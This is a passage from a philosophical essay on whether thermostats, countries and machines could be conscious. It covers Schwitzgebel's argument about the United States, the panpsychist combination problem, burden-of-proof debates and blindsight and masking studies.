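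This example is not convincing on its own. A kitchen with a clock in it tells the time only in the sense that the clock does, and a theorist could say that experience belongs only to the smallest set of parts that runs the program. Percy considered a similar reply and pointed out that brains probably have redundant parts. If so, several slightly different sets of neurons might each be enough, with no single smallest set. That makes it hard to say exactly where the conscious system ends, but it doesn't justify including the river.

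Percy ended by recommending that computational theorists accept consciousness almost everywhere. The input–output thesis already implies this, so the trilemma does not undermine it. But if every boundary marks out a system, the metal strip, the thermostat, and the thermostat with its heater are three overlapping subjects, and there are countless others. This leaves open whether they share any experiences.

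### Whether the United States is conscious

The same freedom to draw boundaries applies to very large systems. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argued that physicalists should take seriously the idea that a country has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its people. ("Materialism" is his word for physicalism.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

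1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who behaved much like us would be conscious even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have widely scattered parts, or parts that were themselves living animals.
4. So a scattered group could be conscious, and it need not be cleverer than a rabbit.
5. The United States has the features that physicalists usually think make brains conscious, at least as much as a rabbit does.
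6. So if physicalism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

To support step 3, Schwitzgebel imagined "supersquids", whose thinking takes place in a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light. He also imagined aliens that look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects inside them instead of neurons. Both kinds of alien can converse as well as a human. He thought refusing to call them conscious would be mere prejudice.

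For step 5, he compared how much information passes between neurons with how much passes between people. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If 1/300 of the stimulation of these cells carries information from other people, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections.

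Schwitzgebel admitted that a large quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, since a huge download would not be conscious. The information also has to guide behaviour. He pointed out that the United States responds to attacks, counts its population, states its positions to other countries and moves its army round mountains.

#### Replies based on how a country works

Andy Clark argued that consciousness requires fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons. Schwitzgebel replied that this would exclude intelligent aliens who think very slowly. Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on the minds of others, much as a column of mercury represents temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answered that citizens are parts of the country, not outside users of it.

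David Chalmers suggested a more persuasive objection, though he did not endorse it. A country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from the connections between them. If two people sat inside a mechanical mammoth and steered it by talking to each other, we would have little reason to think the mammoth was a third conscious being. Schwitzgebel replied that specialised parts of a rabbit's brain also do much of its visual processing and then pass on the results, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two. But the rabbit comparison does not fully answer the objection, because a general can understand a war, while no part of a rabbit's visual system can understand what the whole rabbit is doing.

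Another reply is that consciousness requires neurons connected as they are in a brain. Schwitzgebel asked what neurons do that nothing else could, and thought the best available answers, such as processing information and monitoring themselves, also apply to the country.

#### Rules against minds within minds

The conclusion would also fail if a conscious being could not have conscious parts. In the 1960s, Putnam proposed that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can feel pain separately. He wanted to rule out the possibility that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature, but gave no other argument. Integrated information theory's exclusion rule has a similar effect.

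The philosopher Ned Block gave a counterexample to Putnam's rule. Suppose that tiny conscious creatures entered a person's brain and took over the work of some neurons. The person would speak and act as before, but the rule implies that the person would no longer be conscious.

François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, a group is not conscious if the only reason it behaves as though it were conscious is that some of its members have conscious thoughts about the group. This might exclude the United States, whose officials and soldiers think about the country as they serve it, but it would not exclude the mammoth, because the insects have no idea of the mammoth. The rule also avoids Block's counterexample.

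Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied to Kammerer with the case of Leo, who handles video from a deep-sea trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo does not know the group exists. On Tuesday, he finds out but works as before. On Wednesday, he is depressed and keeps working only because he feels an obligation to the group. By Thursday, he has recovered and no longer needs that motive. On one reading of Kammerer's rule, the group stops seeing the trench on Wednesday and sees it again on Thursday, even though its behaviour never changes.

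This is an odd result, but Schwitzgebel did not consider it decisive, because he thinks every theory of consciousness has some odd results. He also questioned Kammerer's reason for the rule, which was that we should not say a group has a mind if the minds of its members already explain what it does. By similar reasoning, a person's cells might explain everything the person does, and we would not need to say the person has a mind. Explanations in terms of the group can also be simpler. An army may have landed in a particular place because that place had the clearest route to the capital, and explaining the landing through every soldier's motives would be far more complicated.

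Schwitzgebel was not sure whether he had given a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to physicalists to find a criterion that excludes it, or a reason to distrust general theories of consciousness. But the input–output thesis implies that the United States has experience if a system's boundary can enclose a group, because the country has inputs and outputs such as imports and exports. The thesis also conflicts with any general rule against minds within minds, because a person and each of their cells have inputs and outputs.

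### Versions of the thesis that could be true or false

A claim can be vague and still be definite enough to assess, as claims about baldness are. The problem with the unqualified input–output thesis is that its implications depend on how someone chooses to describe an object, and no choice of description can determine whether the object feels anything. A defender can fix this by saying what counts as a system with inputs and outputs:

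| What counts | Thermostat | Rock | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that affects its surroundings and is affected by them, within any boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything that runs a program with inputs and at least two states, by Chalmers's definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything that people designed, or natural selection shaped, to respond to signals | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Anything that runs a particular complex program | No | No | Depends on the program |

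If every cause counts as an input and every effect as an output, the thesis is definite, but it amounts to the claim that every object has experience, along with countless arbitrary collections of objects. Chalmers's definition is much more precise about programs, but it still includes the rock. The thesis is also definite if it requires a particular complex program and specifies which one, but then it is a form of functionalism and no longer applies to every system with inputs and outputs.

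The definition that requires design or natural selection comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "input" and "output". It includes thermostats and bacteria and excludes rocks, though it has borderline cases. Its weakness is that experience would depend on an object's history. If a lump of metal happened to form naturally into an exact copy of a thermostat, the copy would have no experience, while the factory-made thermostat would. Both would respond to heat in the same way, so a defender of this definition would need to explain why their origins affect what they feel.

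## How small minds could combine into larger ones

Most panpsychists hold that a person's brain contains a vast number of tiny subjects, yet the person seems to have one mind. The combination problem is the difficulty of explaining how those subjects could make up that mind. It is most serious for constitutive panpsychism, the view that human experience is made up of the experiences of more basic things, much as a forest is made up of trees. William James stated the problem in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890, and the philosopher William Seager named it in 1995.

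### James's hundred feelings

James imagined packing a hundred feelings as close together as possible. Each would remain "shut in its own skin, windowless", with no knowledge of the others. If the group as a whole also had a feeling, it would be a 101st feeling. A law of nature might make this new feeling appear whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from them.

William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however close together the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word. If they read their words aloud in order, each man would hear the sentence, but there would still be only twelve minds. So communication between minds does not obviously create another mind.

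James's own argument rested on the general claim that nothing really combines. In his view, water is only hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and its apparently new properties are the effects those atoms have on other things, such as our senses. Chalmers replies in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* that most philosophers reject this claim, since they think molecules exist whether or not anyone observes them. Present-day writers usually take James's example of a hundred feelings to show something about minds in particular. Anyone who knows where all the bricks are can work out that there is a house, but knowing what each of the hundred feelings is like does not seem to reveal whether there is a 101st.

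### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers divides the problem into three parts, because every experience has a subject, particular qualities and a structure. The part about subjects is James's question of how, together, many small subjects could make up a large one.

Panpsychists need to explain how a few basic qualities could yield all the colours, sounds, smells and tastes that people experience. Chalmers calls this the palette problem. Physics describes only a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge. If each is a simple form of experience, as panpsychist Russellian monists believe, there should be only a handful of basic qualities too. It is easy to understand how one person who sees some red and some white in the same place sees pink, but if one subject sees red and another sees white, it does not follow that anyone sees pink.

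Luke Roelofs suggests that people cannot recognise the basic qualities because they never experience them alone, so there may be very few. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Turausky has considered whether a single quality might contain all the others, as white light contains all the colours. Patrick Lewtas instead supposes that basic matter has a separate quality for every basic quality in human experience. His proposal needs no mixing, but Chalmers points out that either most of these qualities have no effects, or the world is much more complicated than the few properties in physics suggest.

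The question about structure arises because experience does not seem to be arranged like a brain. A clear blue sky looks smooth and continuous, while the brain activity of someone looking at it involves billions of separate particles. Chalmers states the difficulty as four claims that apparently cannot all be true:

1. The structure of basic experiences matches the structure that physics describes.
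2. Basic experiences make up the structure of human experience.
3. Basic physical things make up the structure of the brain.
4. The structure of human experience does not match the structure of the brain.

Russellian monism seems to require the first claim and constitutive panpsychism the second. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that experience matches the information in the brain rather than the physical layout of its parts. For example, the visual field corresponds closely to the visual information the brain represents. But in physics, that information is only one abstract pattern among many. A panpsychist has to explain why a person's experience follows this pattern rather than the arrangement of mass and charge. Goff has suggested that both have corresponding experiences, which would mean that a brain contains far more consciousness than people suppose.

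Some panpsychists argue against physicalism by claiming that introspection reveals what experience is. If it does, it should also reveal the billions of tiny experiences that, on their view, make up our own, yet nobody who looks inward finds them. Chalmers answers that introspection might reveal what an experience is like without revealing what it is made of.

He adds that a complete solution must address all of these questions, and that separate solutions might conflict. Roelofs similarly calls the combination problem "a combination of problems" in The Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, but thinks it unreasonable to demand that panpsychists already know how particles' minds combine. The ancient atomist Epicurus could not have described the true chemistry of atoms, and his readers did not need that description to take atoms seriously. This is a fair answer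 to the complaint that the details are missing, but several philosophers have made the stronger argument that subjects cannot combine at all.

### Goff's itchy twin

In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Goff imagines an exact physical copy of himself in which every particle feels an itch. If someone stabs this "itchy twin", he screams and runs away but feels no pain. He finds his way around a room without any visual experience. Although each of his particles has an experience, the twin as a whole has none. Goff calls such creatures microexperiential zombies. In other versions, every particle smells roast beef, or some particles itch while others are in pain.

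Goff uses "conceivable" to mean that nobody could rule out such a creature by reasoning alone, however well they reasoned. Something can be conceivable in this sense even if people can't picture it, such as an object with a million sides.

His argument has the same form as the zombie argument that many panpsychists use against physicalism:

| | Against physicalism | Against constitutive panpsychism |
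|---|---|---|
| What is conceivable | A physical copy of a person with no experience | A physical copy of a person whose particles have experience but which has none as a whole |
| The next step | What is conceivable in this way is possible | What is conceivable in this way is possible |
| Conclusion | Physical facts alone do not make up human experience | Physical facts and particles' experiences together do not make up human experience |

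A panpsychist could deny that whatever is conceivable is possible, but could then no longer use the zombie argument against physicalism. Goff made a similar complaint in 2006 about Strawson's argument against brute emergence. He replied that panpsychism requires human experience to emerge from particles' experiences, which may be just as hard to understand as experience emerging from matter that has none.

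The panpsychist's safer reply is to deny that the itchy twin is conceivable. We know what an itch is like, but not what an electron's experience is like. If we did, we might see that such experiences, suitably arranged, have to form a larger one. Chalmers makes this point using Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact. Even if she also learned what it is like to be a quark, it seems that she still could not work out what it is like to see red. Chalmers considers this inconclusive because we know so little about what she would have learned.

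This reply makes panpsychism harder to refute but also less useful as an explanation. A physicalist can say just as fairly that zombies seem conceivable only because we do not know enough about the brain. Strawson also appeals to ignorance when he suggests that consciousness may have an aspect we do not yet understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* includes Goff's objection that if hidden properties are needed anyway, they might produce human experience without conscious particles. The itchy twin does not affect the argument that experience is the inner nature of matter, because that argument does not depend on explaining human minds.

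### Coleman's argument from points of view

In *The Real Combination Problem*, Coleman (2014) argued that panpsychists have set themselves an impossible task. They want to explain human minds in terms of particles' experiences, but they also believe that each of those experiences belongs to a tiny subject. He thinks no collection of small subjects could explain a large one.

A point of view depends on what a subject does not experience as well as on what it does. Suppose one subject experiences only red and another only blue. A larger subject that contained both points of view would have to experience only red and also only blue, which is a contradiction. It could experience red and blue together, but that would be a third point of view.

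A panpsychist can answer that a whole doesn't have to share its parts' limitations. A kitchen has no bed, but the house it is in can have one. Similarly, the larger subject could have the small subject's experience of red and also experience blue. This removes the contradiction but partly concedes Coleman's point, because the larger subject has the small one's experience but not its point of view.

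Another response is to deny that subjects exist, as James, Bertrand Russell and the physicist Ernst Mach sometimes came close to doing. If experiences occur without anyone having them, there are no subjects to combine. But some experiences occur together, as one person's do, while others occur apart. Chalmers points out that we would still have to explain how separate streams of experience could form a single new stream.

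Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, distinguish two readings of the problem in the literature. On the weaker reading, which they call the "no-necessitation view", particles' experiences do not guarantee, in a way that reason could establish, that any larger experience exists. On the stronger reading, the combination of subjects makes no sense at all. Goff's itchy twin supports the weaker reading, and Coleman's argument supports the stronger one. A panpsychist could accept the weaker conclusion and add a law of nature that produces a large subject whenever small ones are arranged in the right way. If Coleman is right, the large subject could still exist alongside the small ones, but it could not consist of them.

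### A bond between subjects

Goff later suggested that small subjects may combine into a large one only if a special relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, holds between them. When people imagine the itchy twin, they think of how far apart its particles are and how they act on one another. The twin may seem conceivable because they leave out the bond.

Russellian monists can accept such a bond because they can say that distance, like mass, has an inner nature that physics does not describe. The bond could be the inner nature of spatial or causal relations.

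Barry Dainton has suggested that the bond is co-consciousness, the relation between two experiences that someone has together. At a concert, for example, a listener sees the violinist and hears the violin in a single experience. People usually explain this by saying that both experiences belong to the listener. Dainton reverses this explanation and says that the experiences belong to one listener because they are co-conscious. One advantage of his proposal is that everyone already knows this relation from their own experience.

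But the bond would have to hold within a brain and stop at its edge. Suppose that A bonds with B, and B bonds with C. If A must then also bond with C, the bond will spread to everything, because everything stands in spatial or causal relations to something else, and there will be one gigantic subject. If A need not bond with C, there may be countless tiny subjects, each a single bonded pair, and none the size of a person. Chalmers concludes that the bond would have to spread just far enough to avoid both results, and no basic relation in physics seems to do that. Integrated information might have roughly the right extent, but it is not a basic relation, so anyone who used it would have to explain how many basic bonds add up to a large one, which is the combination problem again.

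Panpsychism faces a further problem if nobody can say what the bond is. A mysterious relation that turns conscious particles into a conscious person might equally turn unconscious particles into one. Goff replies that panpsychists would at least have something to say about the inner nature of matter.

In *Against Phenomenal Bonding* (2021), the philosopher Siddharth argued that the proposal does not address the combination problem. Gregory Miller replied that Siddharth had misunderstood which problem the bond was meant to solve. On one reading of the combination problem, a bond could explain why the itchy twin is impossible, because it supplies something that the description of the twin left out. A bond could not help if, as on the other reading, large subjects made of small ones are contradictory, since no relation between two things can make a contradiction true.

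### Shared experiences

Roelofs rejects the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject. On this view, a whole inherits the experiences of its parts, much as a dent in a car door is also a dent in the car. Chalmers describes one version in which every composite thing inherits its parts' experiences and another in which this happens only if the parts are suitably related.

On the version without conditions, a table inherits experiences from its particles, and so does any other collection of particles that counts as a thing. The version with conditions needs a rule about which relations matter. Chalmers objects to both versions on the grounds that the small subjects could conceivably have their experiences without the whole inheriting any of them. For inheritance to hold anyway, it would have to be a necessary truth that nobody could discover by reasoning. Many physicalists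 say that the identity of pain with a brain state is a truth of this kind, but panpsychists generally reject that answer.

If experiences can be shared, subjects might also overlap. Suppose a person experiences A and B together, and B and C together, but not A and C together. There might then be two subjects who share the experience of B. Two unusual kinds of case could be real examples of this.

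#### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients after this operation. When they flashed a word to the left of where a patient was looking, the information reached only the right half of the brain. The left half usually controls speech, so the patient would often say they had seen nothing, even as their left hand picked out the object the word named.

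Split-brain patients mostly behave as one person in daily life. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests of two patients who could say, or indicate with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view. But they could not compare an image on the left with one on the right. Each patient might be one subject with divided perception, or two subjects who exchange some information through the remaining connections between the hemispheres. There might also be two overlapping subjects who share some experiences, such as moods.

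Split-brain patients show that cutting connections in the brain can prevent a person from bringing information together, but not that a whole mind is normally made of two smaller ones. Before some brain operations, doctors anaesthetise one half of the brain at a time, and many patients can still respond with either half awake. Each half therefore seems able to support a conscious subject on its own, but it may not be a separate subject when both are working. A person with an intact brain could be one subject who would be replaced by two if the connections were cut, just as one flame can become two without having contained two flames.

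#### Twins joined at the brain

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay sensory signals. Their family and doctors have described each girl responding to things that only the other could see or touch. Tatiana reportedly once tried to scrape ketchup off her tongue when only Krista was eating it. The twins have different tastes and personalities, and people who know them treat them as two people.

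If both girls share a single experience of ketchup, an experience can belong to two subjects with different points of view. But the bridge might send similar signals to both brains and cause two similar experiences, as one bell causes a separate experience of sound in each person who hears it. The girls would probably behave the same way in either case. Most of the evidence also comes from observations at home or in clinics rather than controlled experiments.

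Even if the twins really share experiences, this would only help Roelofs show that two subjects can overlap. A constitutive panpsychist also has to show that many small subjects can make up a larger one, and nobody has evidence of a third subject who has all the experiences of both twins.

### Fusion

Seager and Mørch hold that small subjects cease to exist when they fuse into a large one, somewhat as two drops of water run together. This avoids the problem of small subjects existing inside a large one. Seager thinks a conscious brain then has no parts at all and is a "big simple". Mørch thinks it still has parts, but that they depend on the whole for their existence, whereas before fusion the whole depended on them.

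Fusion answers Coleman's objection because it leaves no small points of view to contradict the large one. But Chalmers asks whether the small subjects exist at the same time as the large one. If they do, they have not fused into it. If they existed only earlier, they may have caused the large subject, but it does not consist of them. Human experience would then be basic, and panpsychists would no longer be explaining how it is built from particles' experiences.

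If small minds combine by fusing, and a particle's experience is the inner nature of its mass and charge, then a particle that fuses with others should disappear as a separate physical thing. Quantum entanglement is a partial example, since two entangled particles have a joint state that neither has alone, and physicists can treat the pair as more basic than either particle. But brains do not seem to have the stable, large-scale entanglement that fusion would require, and the quantum state of a large part of the brain has a very different structure from experience. David Papineau has argued more generally that neuroscience and cell biology show no sign of new causal powers that appear along with consciousness.

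Mørch developed her account using integrated information theory, which could specify which systems fuse. Whether something is a subject then depends on its surroundings, as it does under that theory's exclusion rule. Chalmers reports that Thomas Nagel suggested a similar view in conversation, starting from properties that are not yet experiences. A particle on its own would be a subject, but in the right kind of complex system it would only contribute to a larger subject. Two particles could therefore be exactly alike in themselves even though only one was a subject.

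A simpler way to avoid combination is to say that a person's mind is the mind of a single particle in the brain, such as a quark, an idea Chalmers compares with Leibniz's monads. But quarks of the same type are physically alike, so if a quark's experience is the inner nature of its physical properties, quarks of that type throughout the universe would have the same human experience. A quark also seems far too simple to have the experience of someone reading a book.

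### A conscious universe

Cosmopsychists start with the experience of the universe as a whole and explain smaller subjects in terms of it. Instead of explaining how subjects add up, they have to explain how one subject divides into many. Siddharth (2024), in *Are composite subjects possible?*, calls this the de-combination problem. The problem arises in the same way as Goff's objection, because one can conceive of a conscious universe in which no smaller thing is conscious.

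Coleman's argument also seems to apply in reverse. Suppose one person tastes coffee while another listens to rain. If the universe has both experiences, its point of view is different from either person's, so it is hard to see how their points of view could simply be parts of the universe's. Identifying each person with the universe creates a worse problem, because the two people would then be identical with each other and have the same experiences.

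Itay Shani accepts that one subject can't wholly account for another and offers only a partial explanation. The universe's capacity for experience would explain why creatures can experience anything, and its perspective would help explain why they have perspectives. This is less mysterious than experience arising from something entirely unlike it, but it leaves some facts about each person unexplained. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff combines a conscious universe with extra laws about when new subjects appear. These laws avoid the conceivability problem but make subjects basic again.

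Starting from the universe may still help with the problem of structure. Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager argue that if the brain's structure does not derive from its particles, nobody needs to explain how billions of separate grains produce a smooth experience of the sky.

### Qualities that nobody experiences

Coleman's own solution is panqualityism, the view that no subject experiences the qualities in basic matter until they play the right part in an organism's thinking and perception. He argues in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* that this leaves his view much better placed than panpsychism, because there are no small subjects to combine.

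Chalmers objects to panqualityism that we can conceive of "awareness zombies", whose brains contain all the same qualities as ours, in the same roles, but who are not aware of them. If ordinary zombies show that experience is more than what the brain does, awareness zombies seem to show the same about awareness. Coleman has defended the view against this objection, but he still needs a reason to explain awareness by what the brain does while refusing to explain redness that way.

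His view also does little to solve the other parts of the problem. A panqualityist still has to explain how a small number of basic qualities produce every colour and smell, and why these qualities form a visual field when they are arranged so differently in the brain.

### Whether the input–output thesis has the same problem

The input–output thesis attributes experience to a thermostat because of what the thermostat does, regardless of whether its particles feel anything. Someone who accepts the thesis can attribute experience to a person for the same reason. Human experience then need not consist of smaller experiences, so the itchy twin does not count against the thesis. Its defenders also need not derive every colour from the inner nature of mass and charge.

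In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici argues that every theory of the mind, not only panpsychism, has to explain how experiences form a unified whole, how they get their structure, and how new ranges of qualities arise. For example, a dualist or a physicalist also has to explain why someone sees a ball and hears it bounce in a single experience. Mendelovici suggests that we may not know key facts about how mental states combine. The argument weakens the combination problem as a reason to prefer other theories to panpsychism, though explaining how one subject's experiences fit together may be easier than explaining how many subjects become one.

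The thesis also implies that a person's body contains many other subjects. The retina takes in light and sends out nerve signals. Each neuron has inputs and outputs, and so do the visual system and each half of the brain. If any group of parts counts as a system, a brain with only ten parts contains 1,023 systems (2¹⁰ − 1). A defender of the thesis has to explain how these subjects' experiences relate to the person's, and each available answer raises problems.

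One answer is that the person has all of the smaller minds' experiences. This brings back Coleman's objection and conflicts with masking experiments, in which the brain responds to an arrow that the person does not see. If the part of the brain that detects the arrow experiences it, and the person has all of that part's experiences, the person should experience the arrow too. A defender could say that people have experiences they are completely unaware of, but then people's reports would be poor evidence of what they experience.

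The defender could instead hold that only one of the overlapping systems is conscious, as integrated information theory does. But the others would still have inputs and outputs, so it would be false that every system with inputs and outputs is sentient.

The remaining answer is that every system has its own experience and none of these experiences includes any other. This is consistent, and it implies that split-brain surgery does not create two new subjects, because each half of the brain was already one. The person's experience is then like James's 101st feeling, except that the thesis provides the rule that produces it. But it becomes unclear who is speaking when someone says "I have a headache". The words are an output of the whole person and also of the left half of the brain, which controls speech in most people. If both are subjects, the same words could report two different experiences,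 and the thesis does not determine which subject "I" refers to.

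## Where the burden of proof lies and what could count as evidence

A thermostat turns the heater on in a cold room whether or not it feels anything, and opening it wouldn't show whether it does. In *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?*, from Conscience and Consciousness, Goff grants that nobody has observed consciousness outside a living brain, but points out that nobody has observed it inside one either. A surgeon sees tissue and a scanner shows blood flow, but people know that experience exists because they have it themselves.

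This makes it equally hard to refute the claim that thermostats have experience and the claim that they have none. Philosophers disagree about what to believe in the meantime and about how much research on human brains can help.

### What behaviour can show

Bayes' theorem describes how evidence should change a belief. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a thermostat has experience, and let *E* be the observation that it turns on the heater when the room is cold. The probability of *H* after the observation is:

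P(*H*|*E*) = P(*E*|*H*)P(*H*) / [P(*E*|*H*)P(*H*) + P(*E*|not *H*)P(not *H*)]

Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability for *H* and expects a working thermostat to turn on the heater 99% of the time, with or without experience. After they see it turn on the heater, their new probability is (0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95), which is still 5%. Someone who starts at 60% stays at 60%, and a million further observations would not bring the two estimates closer. If the behaviour were four times as probable with experience as without it, one observation would raise the 5% to about 17%.

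Other people's experience is also hidden, yet hardly anyone doubts it. The National Humanities Center's *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011) calls this the "other minds problem". Each of us has to infer other people's feelings from what they do and say, but the inference is about as safe as expecting apples to fall down. It is safe largely because other people, unlike thermostats, have bodies and brains like ours, so it would be strange if only one of us felt anything.

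Behaviour is hard to interpret even in animals. Muehlhauser described a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked "nonchalant", and he first thought that a conscious animal would have writhed in agony. But crabs differ from humans in many ways, and he allowed that this might be what a crab in agony looks like. He wrote that researchers barely know which kinds of evidence are relevant, apart from what people report about themselves.

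Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *What Things Really Feel?* that no physical observation could reveal which things feel. If feelings are something extra to the physical world, and physics already accounts for everything a brain does, then feelings do not cause people to say that they have them. Physicalists can reject the first assumption because they think a feeling is a physical process with effects like any other, but they still have to discover which process it is.

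A reader of Overcoming Bias thought that inspecting a system's inner workings would settle whether it is sentient. Reading a program's code shows whether it adds two and two or just prints "2+2=4", and researchers could similarly check whether a machine that claims to have feelings does what a brain does. This would be useful evidence about a machine that resembles a brain, but not about a thermostat, because people already agree about what happens inside a thermostat and disagree only about whether that is enough for experience.

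### Hanson's presumption

Hanson bases his default assumption on a preference for simple rules. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes him as saying that it is simplest to presume either that all computational, creature-like systems feel or that none do. Since he feels, he leans towards the view that "pretty much everything feels something". He adds that many things might not know that they feel, and that what they feel might not be very interesting.

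This presumption has some appeal if a basic law of nature connects physical processes with feelings. The laws of physics contain no special terms for mammals or carbon, so it would be surprising if this law applied only to creatures with a cerebral cortex.

But there are many possible rules between "all" and "none". Suppose the universal rule is so simple that it is 100 times as probable as any one restrictive rule. If 300 restrictive rules are worth considering, together they are three times as probable as the universal rule, which therefore has a probability of only 25%. It would be the best single guess but probably wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule can be simpler than each of its rivals without being more probable than all of them together.

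The presumption is also much weaker if no basic law is involved. Digestion is a complicated process that some organisms carry out, and nobody would determine which things digest by looking for the simplest possible rule. If consciousness is similar, as many physicalists believe, we should expect a complicated answer.

### The presumption against experience that explains nothing

Others prefer the opposite default and ascribe experience only where it helps explain something. Once we know how a thermostat's metal strip switches on the heater, adding that the strip feels cold explains nothing more.

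SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness must be adaptive* (2024) gives an evolutionary version of this argument. An animal needs energy to build and maintain a model of itself or its surroundings, so natural selection should favour such a model only if it improves the animal's chances of reproducing. If an insect withdraws from damage but neither learns from it nor changes its behaviour flexibly, there is no reason to think it feels pain. SelfAwarePatterns concedes that, strictly speaking, we do not know that it feels no pain.

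This is a good argument about capacities that need their own machinery. It is less convincing if experience automatically accompanies any processing of information. Blood is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, so natural selection did not have to favour redness separately. Chalmers's double-aspect principle would make a thermostat's experience a similar by-product.

Goff has a more serious objection to the presumption. If we should believe only in what we can observe, or in what helps to explain our observations, we should not believe in consciousness at all, and it would be simpler to regard people as complicated mechanisms. He thinks Daniel Dennett is consistent in accepting this consequence. Goff's own rule makes an exception for anything we know better than we know the results of observation, and he thinks each person's own consciousness meets that condition.

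The exception is reasonable, but it covers only a person's own experience and gives no direct reason to believe that a thermostat has any. The presumption can therefore survive in a weaker form, in which people accept experience in themselves, infer it in creatures that resemble them, and ask what attributing it to anything else would explain.

Hanson could reply that a theory isn't less simple just because it says more of something exists. Astronomers assume that gravity works in galaxies nobody has seen, and this is simpler than assuming that it stops somewhere, even though it means believing in more gravity. The comparison would be fair if we knew of a law connecting experience with information processing. But astronomers have tested the law of gravity in many places, whereas each of us has direct knowledge only of our own experience.

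### McClelland's agnosticism

A third option is to have no default. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that beliefs about conscious machines should rest on solid scientific evidence, not on intuition, dogma or speculation. He thinks those who tie consciousness to biology and those who tie it to function both overestimate what the evidence shows. Scientists have learned about consciousness by studying humans and other animals, and he argues that they hit an "epistemic wall" when they try to apply this knowledge to artificial intelligence.

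McClelland calls his position "hard-ish" agnosticism. According to the University of Cambridge, where he works, he expects a valid test for machine consciousness to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, but he does not claim that it will be impossible forever.

McClelland's argument concerns hypothetical advanced systems that would share many features with conscious creatures. He accepts that people can deny consciousness to the language models of the time, so he does not ask them to suspend judgement about every machine. A thermostat has far fewer signs of consciousness than a language model. He also observes that panpsychists can speculate that everything is conscious because consciousness is difficult to disprove.

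Someone could still be agnostic about whether thermostats are conscious, either by declining to give a probability or by giving a wide range, such as 0.1% to 20%. Both are honest responses to weak evidence. Agnosticism does not mean giving every possibility a probability of 50%. If the simplest conscious things might be particles, thermostats, worms or mammals, at most one of these answers is right, so they cannot all have a probability of 50%. An agnostic can also think that a dog is much more likely to be conscious than a thermostat, and people may still have reasons to be cautious in how they treat a being that might be conscious.

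### Claims that nobody can rule out

In 1952 Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could prove that it was not there, but he thought this was no reason to believe in it. Critics can say the same of a thermostat's experience. If "nobody can rule it out" were a good defence, it would also support the claim that thermostats feel only on Tuesdays, or only when the house is empty. These claims contradict one another, so the fact that nobody can refute them is not a reason to believe any of them.

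The criticism is right, but it does not show that a thermostat's experience is as improbable as the teapot. We know how teapots are made and have good reason to think that nobody put one into that orbit, but we know much less about how experience arises. We therefore have better grounds for assigning a very low probability to the teapot than for assigning an equally low one to the thermostat's experience.

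This criticism does not refute Chalmers's cautious claim about the thermostat. But defenders of the input–output thesis need a positive argument, and so does anyone who says that a thermostat definitely feels nothing.

### Human processing without reported experience

The best empirical challenge to the input–output thesis comes from people who respond to things they say they do not experience. In his blog post *The Best of the Worst*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad writes that the brain "not only can but does" deliver information without anyone feeling it.

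#### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects in an area where they say they see nothing, an ability called blindsight. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost most of the left half of his field of vision after an operation on the right side of his brain. They asked him to point to lights flashed in the blind area, and had him guess whether a line shown there was vertical or horizontal, or whether a letter was an X or an O. He did well if the shapes were large enough, but insisted he was only guessing.

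In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested another patient, G.Y. On each trial he said whether a pattern had appeared in his blind area, then bet a small or large amount of money on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time but placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers. If he had known when he was right, he could have won more by betting high on those trials.

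The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is poor conscious vision. Some patients report a vague impression that something is there, and they may be reluctant to call this seeing. If he is right, blindsight is much weaker evidence against the thesis. His explanation fits less well with tasks in which people with normal vision miss an image entirely.

#### Masked numbers

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press one button if a number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number, the screen showed another number for 43 milliseconds, between strings of random letters that hid it. People answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. In separate tests, they could not reliably tell whether a hidden number had been shown.

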